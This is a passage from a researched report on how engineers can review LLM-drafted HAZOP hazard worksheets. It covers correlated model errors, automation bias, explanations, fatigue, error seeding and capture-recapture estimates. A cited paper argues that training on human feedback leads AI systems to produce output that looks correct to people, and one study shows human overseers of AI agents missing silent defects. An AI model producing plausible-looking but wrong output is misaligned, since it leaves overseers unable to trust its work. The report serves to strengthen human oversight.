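The models also rated the quality of the cases, and agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa was between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This understates how close the ratings were, because the measure treats ratings of 3 and 4 as complete disagreement. Still, a team shouldn't use one model's score to decide which cases need a human reviewer.

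Nobody had a full list of the flaws in the four cases, so the experiment can't show what share the models found. It does show that the models made errors on flaws that are easy to verify. In the safety case for a drug pump, two claims have the label G3. The claim that the pump prevents overinfusion has no support, while the one about underinfusion has plenty. Gemini reported both as unsupported. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and duplicate labels, although a few lines of code would find every duplicate label. They also raised issues about documents they hadn't received, which creates extra work for the human reviewer.

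In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) tried to automate the grading of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for safety cases about an adaptive cruise control and a protection system at the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had graded how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, giving 0 for a missing or unusable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 2 for one that was specific and reasonable. Their agreement was poor to moderate, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.44.

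The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to convert the text into numbers. They trained classifiers mainly on defeaters that both people had graded the same way, then tested them on defeaters the two had graded differently. The average F1 score was 0.84, but it seems to count a grade as correct if it matches either person's, which would make a high score easier to reach.

That makes the test very easy. For "what" and "why", the two people used only grades 1 and 2 in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, either grade matched one of them. Based on the published counts and kappas, giving every defeater a 2 would match at least one person about 93% of the time. The classifier that the researchers considered best gave a 2 in 92% of cases, compared with 55% and 68% for the two people, so it would have removed very little as a filter. Its F1 scores against each person separately were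 between 0.43 and 0.69.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. But the researchers had chosen the test items because the two people disagreed on them, so this comparison was bound to favour the classifier.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A second model helps most if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two models check a draft with 120 faults and each misses a fifth of them. The first leaves 24. If the second model's misses are unrelated to the first's, about 5 faults remain after both checks. If it misses 80% of the faults that the first missed, about 19 remain.

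Evidence from outside safety engineering suggests that models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were accurate overall. Using a reviewing model from a different developer than the drafting model should therefore help, but switching to a stronger reviewing model may make its errors more similar to the drafting model's.

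In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, whereas it would fall by 67% if their errors were independent.

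How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%.

These figures don't carry over directly to worksheets. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so two models sometimes pick the same one by coincidence, whereas they can write false HAZOP rows in many different ways. But two models that both omit the air entering the column make exactly the same mistake. The team can test a possible reviewing model on the rows that experts marked as faulty in the pilot and count how many it accepts.

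Majority voting is a particularly bad way to find hazards, because it discards any hazard that only one model proposes. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. To find missing items, the team should collect everything that any model proposes, even though that means more reading. Constitutional Meta-STPA likewise shows engineers where models disagree instead of averaging the results, but reviewers should still read the rows on which the models agree.

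### Choosing what to read first

Sorting is safer than filtering as long as someone reads the whole list, because it deletes nothing. If reviewers run out of time, the rows at the bottom go unread, which has the same effect as filtering them out.

The team could sort the rows by the model's own confidence ratings. Constitutional Meta-STPA requires the model to label each item as high, medium or low confidence, but the published tests don't show whether the high-confidence items are more often right. Suppose the labels are quite informative, so that half of the 50 low-confidence rows in a table of 200 are faulty, but only a tenth of the other 150 are. Reading only the low-confidence rows could then reveal 25 of the 40 faults with a quarter of the work. It would miss the 15 faults in rows labelled medium or high confidence, some of which may concern the furnace.

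Sorting by consequence puts the furnace first, regardless of the model's confidence. But the severity ratings shouldn't come from the model. The models in *SAFARI* often assigned no integrity level to cases that experts had put at level A, B or C, so sorting by the models' ratings would put these hazards at the bottom. Gangopadhyay and colleagues treat generated severity ratings as candidates for experts to judge.

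The team already has a better ranking, because it has judged the worst credible accident in each section of the plant. Software can assign rows to sections by the equipment numbers on the drawing. Engineers then read every row about the furnace, the hot oil circuit and the column, and use the model's confidence only to order the rest. If they run out of time, the unread rows concern spoiled batches and lost production, and the team can list them as unreviewed. Ranking by section also shows where to search for hazards that have no row, which ranking individual rows cannot do.

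## Checking items that read as if they were correct

Filtering and sorting give the plant's engineers a shorter list, but most of the faulty rows left on it look right. Such a row has a cause, a consequence and a safeguard in the correct columns, and it names equipment that the plant has, so an engineer can easily approve it without checking it.

### Why fluent text is hard to check

When a colleague writes a detailed HAZOP row, it usually means that they studied the drawing, and a vague row may mean that they were in a hurry. A model can write a detailed row without tracing anything on the drawing, so detail in its rows is not a sign of care.

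Work that looks finished can still be badly wrong. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs for an old competition in which teams of statisticians estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three programs failed to run. Of the 17 that ran, eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, but five were far off, two of them by more than 100 billion standard deviations. The causes were subtle mistakes in the code, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. The researchers could expose these mistakes by running the programs on data with known answers, but reviewers can't test a HAZOP row that way.

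Longer explanations make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans recruited online to estimate how likely LLM answers were to be right. In one part of the study, answers came with a long explanation of roughly 60 to 120 words, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted the longer versions more. But in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had received the higher confidence only 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so an engineer with a drawing should do better.

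The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better when the wording matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. HAZOP rows normally don't express uncertainty, so reviewers lack this cue.

Generated text is often unnecessarily long. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and in real use clinicians had to edit nearly all of them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes extra editing to errors and unnecessary details in the drafts.

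Rejecting a row also takes more work than accepting it, because the engineer has to find the drawing, trace the control loop and write down what would really happen, rather than just read the row. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. If engineers do the same, they will be least careful when checking rows about interactions between several pieces of equipment, where they are most likely to need the drawing.

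### What wrong advice does to trained people

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

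*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear regulation, reports that professional pilots made similar mistakes in realistic cockpit simulators. Some had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false alert, but then did. An engineer's sincere promise to check every row is therefore weak evidence that she will.

In the largest of the medical experiments that Stein describes, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 American states written cases with AI predictions. Accurate predictions raised the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

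*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar effect from LLM advice in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

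Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

A study of mammogram reading shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

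| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large even for the most experienced readers, but rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement and can't be settled by checking a drawing. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have made the later errors more convincing. A HAZOP draft that starts with simple, correct rows about a storage tank could have the same effect, which is another reason to start with the furnace.

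Most of this research used tasks that last seconds or minutes. Stein expects the slower pace of document review to prevent some hasty judgements, but also sees a risk that reviewers will learn over months that the tool is usually right and checking is rarely worth the effort. A tool that is right 95% of the time might then do the most damage after reviewers have stopped checking its output.

### Experts resist better, and averages often improve

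Some experts resist wrong advice much better than the radiologists did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Explanations written by an LLM improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians resisted bad advice even when it came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas others treat it as part of the evidence.

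Each of the six engineers at the plant is an expert on some rows but not others. The electrical engineer may know exactly what happens when the pump's motor trips but very little about what hot oil does in a stagnant furnace tube. The team should give each row to the person who knows the equipment, even if that makes the rows harder to divide evenly.

Assistance can also do more good than harm on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a trade-off that a hospital might reasonably accept.

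In a HAZOP, whether corrections outweigh errors depends on which rows they affect. Correcting 110 descriptions of minor production losses would not offset wrongly accepting one safeguard on the furnace, so the team can't infer from a better average that the dangerous rows have improved.

### Whether explanations help

Asking the model to explain its reasoning for each row may not help the reviewer catch errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations made no significant difference to the harm from biased predictions, and clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points of accuracy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

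Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same with 320 laypeople. Participants used a table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed.

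Two other experiments are more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw an LLM explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, so they still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

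*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's diagnoses with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the answer. The step-by-step version was also correct slightly more often, which could explain some of the gain. Its advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong.

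The third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, did worse than the others when the first suggestion was wrong. Radiologists still chose that suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five gives an illusion of completeness, citing research on Fischhoff's fault trees. A HAZOP row that lists five possible causes of low flow may create the same illusion, so reviewers should write down their own causes before reading the list.

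One plausible way to reconcile these results is that an explanation helps when readers can check it against something in front of them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test the reasoning, whereas a table with a student's study time and parents' education doesn't establish whether the student passed. In a HAZOP, the evidence is usually on the drawing, so a useful explanation would be a short chain of causes that names the valve or sensor at each step. A persuasive paragraph takes longer to read without giving the engineer anything more to check.

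Citations have a similar problem. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When most of those judging a question thought at least one source did, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But in some cases the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

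These numbers are small, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. They still show why an engineer who opens a citation also has to ask whether the document would be any different if the row were false.

### A procedure for one row

Suppose the draft for the kerosene unit contains this row, which is invented but typical of a plausible mistake:

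| Column | Generated entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Low flow in the hot oil circuit |
| Cause | Circulation pump fails |
| Consequence | Column cools and production stops; the temperature controller adjusts the gas valve and keeps the furnace within its limits |
| Existing safeguard | Temperature controller |
| Risk | Low |
| Recommendation | None |
| Source | Control description, section 4 |

If the team analysed the furnace before opening the draft, its own worksheet will probably contradict this row. An engineer without such a worksheet could review the row as follows.

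The engineer hides the model's risk rating, along with the consequence, safeguard and recommendation, which would reveal it. She can do this by hiding columns in a spreadsheet. She now sees only that the circulation pump fails and the oil flow drops.

With the drawing open, the reviewer writes her own assessment of what would happen and how serious it would be, such as "furnace overheats, possible fire, high risk". If other engineers are reviewing the same row, they should each write an answer before they talk. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, so adding reviewers doesn't guarantee independent checks.

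**Opening the cited source.** She uncovers the row and reads in section 4 of the control description that the temperature controller adjusts the gas valve to maintain the set temperature. The citation is real and seems to support the row, but it shows only that a controller exists, not what it would do after a pump failure. The sentence would be there whether or not the furnace was safe in that case.

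**Test the causal step against this plant.** She writes the chain with a direction for each change and finds each item on the drawing:

pump stops → oil flow falls → reboiler gets less heat → column temperature falls → controller opens the gas valve → furnace temperature rises

The generated row might be true of a plant with the temperature sensor at the furnace outlet, so it sounds reasonable to someone who knows such plants. In this plant, the sensor is on the column. The engineer may have made the same wrong assumption in her own answer, and this step gives her another chance to catch it.

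**The reviewer records her reason.** She marks the row as wrong and writes "sensor is on the column, so the controller opens the gas valve when the pump fails". She then corrects the rating and recommends a flow sensor that shuts off the furnace. A correct row also needs a reason, such as "drawing shows the flow sensor closing the gas valve". "Agreed" or "looks reasonable" would fit any row in the worksheet, so it doesn't show that anyone checked this one.

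Nobody has tested this whole procedure on HAZOP worksheets. It also takes longer than reading the row and ticking a box. If it raises the average from 6 minutes a row to 8, reviewing 200 rows takes almost 7 hours more. In the most favourable of the earlier examples, where 20% of the 200 rows are faulty, that would cut the time saved from about 9 hours to less than 3.

The team could save time by using the full procedure only for dangerous sections and for rows in other sections that end without a recommendation. Wrongly accepting "no action needed" can leave a hazard unprotected, whereas someone will probably object to an unnecessary recommendation before any money is spent on it.

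### What it costs to make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, though people still followed many wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the steps that reduced this reliance most. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

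A later comparison by Bo and colleagues (2025), summarised by Marusich and colleagues, found that some ways of reducing over-reliance on LLMs made people take longer to decide. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also took slightly longer when they answered first. Some of them didn't follow the instructions, so the plant can't rely on its engineers to cover the columns voluntarily. The worksheet software can hide the model's entries until the engineer has saved her own, though she could still type "medium" in every row without assessing it.

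Answering first doesn't reliably protect a correct answer either. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians answered before they saw the model's answer, but when they were right and the model was wrong, they still abandoned their answer about a third of the time. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, so answering first probably helps, but the engineer still needs to check the causal chain after uncovering the row.

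People can also become too attached to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. This attachment matters less if the engineer has to explain why she accepts or rejects each row.

A gentler option is to warn reviewers only about suspicious items. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

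That is a useful gain for very little effort, but the trial presented the two cues together, so it can't show which of them worked. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake about the temperature controller as the drafting model, the row gets a green light, and the engineer may check it less carefully than if there were no light.

### How long to review at a stretch

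Tired reviewers follow even a good procedure mechanically. No one has measured a time limit for checking LLM-drafted hazard analyses, so the closest figures come from software reviews. Fagan observed in 1976 that inspection teams found errors less efficiently after about two hours and recovered after doing something else. He recommended at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours. SmartBear, after its study at Cisco, advised code reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The New South Wales guidelines set a longer limit of half a day, but for meetings in which people produce the analysis together, which is probably less monotonous than checking finished rows alone.

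At 8 minutes a row, an engineer can check 15 rows in a two-hour session. A hundred rows would take seven sessions, or three and a half days at two sessions a day. Checking them all in one 13-hour session would take about the same number of hours and probably produce a worse review.

The team can look for signs of fatigue in its own records. If it shuffles the rows within each section of the plant before the review, the first and last half hours of a session should contain similar shares of faulty rows on average. If the engineers still make steadily fewer corrections towards the end of sessions, that would suggest they should stop earlier.

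## Measuring what the review missed

The plant's engineers sign the 200-row worksheet after correcting 52 rows. Neither the signature nor the number of corrections shows how many faulty rows remain. The signed worksheet still contains 3 faulty rows if the draft had 55, but 98 if it had 150. To estimate how many remain, the team needs to estimate its detection rate, the share of faults that reviewers find. It also has to repeat the measurement from time to time, because the rate may fall as the drafts improve.

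### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People who search images for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, called their performance "disturbingly inaccurate". In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

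When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one and give up searching sooner, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. Their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering explained most of the extra misses in most of the analyses, although the researchers think rarity also has some direct effect.

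Checking a worksheet is much slower than Dewis and colleagues' task, in which people made 1,420 quick decisions about letters, so their result may not carry over. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the tendency to miss rare targets depends on how common each kind of target is, not how common targets are overall. Reviewers could therefore miss a rare kind of fault even in a draft where 40% of the rows are faulty. For example, a worksheet with 80 faulty rows may contain only two false safeguards on the furnace, and reviewers busy correcting duplicates could miss both.

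Warning the engineers that such faults exist may not help much. In an experiment described in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, errors depended on how common the targets actually were, not on what participants had been told, though participants may not have believed the instructions. Rarity can also cause false alarms. In research described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, people started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became infrequent. Engineers who rarely see a serious fault might similarly start "correcting" harmless wording.

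Detection also declines with time on task, a finding that *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Like Bainbridge's half-hour limit, those times apply to watching for signals, not to reading worksheets. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that some of the decline may come from people demanding stronger evidence before they respond, rather than from becoming less able to tell targets from everything else.

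Experiments with AI output show low detection rates, but they don't isolate the effect of rarity. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of the omissions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Asking the plant's engineers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they find.

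### Why a better draft may not give a cleaner worksheet

A better draft could leave just as many errors in the final document even if reviewers never got bored. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who keeps checking a draft until further checking costs more than it is expected to save. In one example, a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The worker should stop when the chance that a defect remains falls to

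5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

This threshold doesn't depend on how good the model is. Whether 30% or 3% of drafts have a defect, the worker lets one through about 0.85% of the time, and a better model only shortens the checking. An escaped defect in a hazard analysis can be much more serious, so the threshold should be far lower, but the same reasoning applies.

If the worker believes the model makes a tenth as many errors as it does, ten times as many defects escape, provided the worker still checks at all. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking briefs against company filings. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who may not weigh the tradeoffs in this way.

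A lower error rate per document doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Planting known errors

To measure the detection rate, someone can place known faults in the draft and count how many the reviewers find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method, called error seeding, for software in the early 1970s.

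In an illustrative example, an engineer who isn't reviewing the worksheet plants 40 errors in it. The reviewers find 26 of them, or 65%, along with 52 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, it contained 52 ÷ 0.65 = 80 real errors, and 28 remain.

The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 50% to 78%, which implies roughly 15 to 53 remaining errors. That range is too wide to certify the worksheet, but a manager could conclude from even the low estimate of 15 that the review is not finished. The team could narrow the interval by pooling the results of four similar worksheets. If reviewers found 104 of 160 planted errors, the interval would run from 57% to 72%.

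The same method can correct a published count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in a sample of 60 papers. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had injected. If real mistakes are about as easy to find as injected ones, those 60 papers contain around 440 real mistakes.

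The team also needs to count the sound rows that reviewers reject, because an engineer who rejected every row would find all 40 planted errors. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that a falling detection rate can reflect either a weaker ability to tell targets from non-targets or a stricter standard for reporting them. If the engineers find fewer planted errors and also reject fewer sound rows, they have probably become more reluctant to object. If they find fewer planted errors but reject more sound rows, they are probably getting worse at telling good rows from bad.

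### Choosing realistic errors

All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers found 65% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the draft would have contained 130 real errors, and 78 would remain instead of 28.

Engineers who invent errors to plant in the review will probably think of mistakes that engineers make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback favours output that looks correct to people. The best errors to plant are therefore faulty rows that the experts confirmed in the pilot or in earlier worksheets, adapted to the new unit. Even these are probably too easy to catch, because somebody has already found them.

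The team should plant several kinds of error and calculate a separate detection rate for each, because an average would hide the differences between them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one AI reviewer caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, at most 36% of numeric contradictions, and no reversed trends. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted errors are malformed rows, of which reviewers find 19, and the other 20 are false safeguards, of which they find 7. The overall rate is still 65%. If reviewers also find 52 real errors, made up of 19 malformed rows and 33 false safeguards, the separate rates imply that the draft contained about 20 malformed rows and 94 false safeguards, so about 62 errors remain.

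Some of the seeded errors should be deletions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed omissions and other errors about equally often, so this weakness may be specific to AI reviewers. Deletions still need to be seeded, particularly if a second model helps with the review.

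### Getting the errors out again

A planted error that reaches the released worksheet could cause an accident, so removing all 40 can't depend on anyone's memory. The safest approach is never to release a seeded copy, even after cleaning it. A coordinator keeps the original draft as the master and gives the reviewers a seeded copy, labelled as a review copy so that nobody orders equipment from it. After the review, the coordinator reveals the planted errors and transfers only the corrections to real rows into the master. Software then checks the master against the list of planted errors and blocks the release if it finds any.

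A planted row may have led a reviewer to change a correct one. For example, the reviewer may have deleted the recommendation for a flow sensor because a planted row listed an existing trip. Someone has to check for such changes. Also, if the coordinator altered or deleted 40 original rows to create the seeds, nobody has reviewed the originals, and reading them takes another 4 hours at 6 minutes a row. Adding the false entries as extra rows avoids this, but the extra rows take just as long to read.

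Airports have a much easier way to do this. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, in which software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener detects it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Many countries require the system, and airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that hadn't. The performance data are classified, though, so outside researchers can't easily tell which settings work best.

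Planting targets can also improve the search it is meant to measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiments, students found 69% of the rare targets when no extra ones were planted and 74% when some were. But in another, there was no benefit for a type of target that was never planted. Planting false safeguards in a worksheet may therefore make reviewers more attentive to safeguards without helping them notice that a shutdown hazard is missing.

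This improvement also biases the measurement. If a draft has 10 faulty rows out of 200, planting errors in 40 sound rows raises the faulty share from 5% to 25%. Reviewers might catch a larger share of the faults in that copy than in an ordinary draft, where faults are rare. With drafts this good, the team should plant only a few errors in each worksheet and combine the results over a longer period.

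### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Deleting a row tests whether reviewers can find a hazard that somebody has already thought of, but it can't show how many hazards are missing from the original draft. Finding those takes a fresh search, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. Capture-recapture compares two or more separate searches to estimate what all of them missed. Biologists developed it to count animals, by marking those they caught and seeing how many turned up in a second catch.

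In the pilot, two engineers analysed a couple of plant sections without seeing the draft. If they do this separately, the team can compare their lists. Say the first finds 24 hazards, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second engineer found 16 of the first engineer's 24, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all hazards, her 20 imply a total of 30:

24 × 20 / 16 = 30

Together, the two found 28 different hazards, so about 2 remain unfound. Because these numbers are small, a 95% interval for the total is wide, from 28 to about 38.

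The calculation assumes that each engineer is no more likely to list a hazard the other listed than one the other missed. Reading the same draft first breaks this assumption, because the draft reminds both engineers of the same hazards and distracts them from others. Their lists could then have 19 hazards in common.

| | Separate analyses | Both read the draft first |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer finds | 24 | 24 |
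| Second engineer finds | 20 | 20 |
| On both lists | 16 | 19 |
| Different hazards found | 28 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 30 | about 25 |
| Estimated unfound | 2 | none |

The plant has not changed. If it has 30 hazards, the engineers who read the draft missed 5 instead of 2, yet their result looks better. The team should therefore apply capture-recapture only to lists the engineers saved before opening the draft or talking to each other.

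Even when the engineers work separately, the estimate can be too low because some hazards are harder to find than others. Imagine that a section has 20 obvious hazards, which both engineers always find, and 20 obscure ones, of which each engineer finds a fifth. On average, each lists 24 hazards, and about 21 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 28, which implies that they missed hardly any, but about 13 obscure hazards are on neither list. The estimate is too high if one engineer concentrates on electrical faults and the other on process chemistry, because their lists then overlap very little.

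Stephen Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections in 1992. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared estimates from several versions with the known numbers of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. Briand's group recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A 2004 review by Håkan Petersson and colleagues found that most evaluations recommended the same approach, but that researchers had published little about using it in real projects.

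In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different hazards found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number found by only one person, where *k* is the number of people. In the first example, 12 hazards are on only one list, so the estimate is 28 + ½ × 12 = 34 instead of 30. For the section with the obscure hazards, it gives about 30, which is still 10 too low. Reviewers can therefore use two lists to show that a search is incomplete, but a low estimate isn't good evidence that it is complete.

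Matching the lists also takes judgement. One engineer may write "air in column" and the other "explosion on start-up". If the team counts these as different hazards, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Someone who knows the plant but didn't write either list should decide which entries match before anyone estimates the total.

### Keeping and interpreting review records

Planted errors and separate analyses are too expensive to use all the time, but a spreadsheet can record what happens to every row at almost no cost. Stein recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or modify AI output, how often they disagree with it and how deeply they verify it. For the worksheet, the team could keep four figures:

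- the acceptance rate, or share of rows that reviewers leave unchanged
- the amendment rate, or share that they change or delete
- the disagreement rate, or share in which the engineer's own assessment, written before she uncovers the model's, differs from it
- the time spent on each row

Rows that reviewers leave for someone else to decide should have their own category, or they may be counted as accepted. Each figure can change for a good or a bad reason.

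| Change | Possible good reason | Possible bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| More rows accepted | The model or the prompt has improved | Reviewers approve rows without checking them |
| More rows amended | Reviewers check more closely | The drafts have become worse, or reviewers change harmless wording |
| Less disagreement | The model's assessments are more accurate | Reviewers look at the model's answer first |
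| Same disagreement, fewer amendments | Reviewers find that their first answers were often wrong | Reviewers notice problems but defer to the model |
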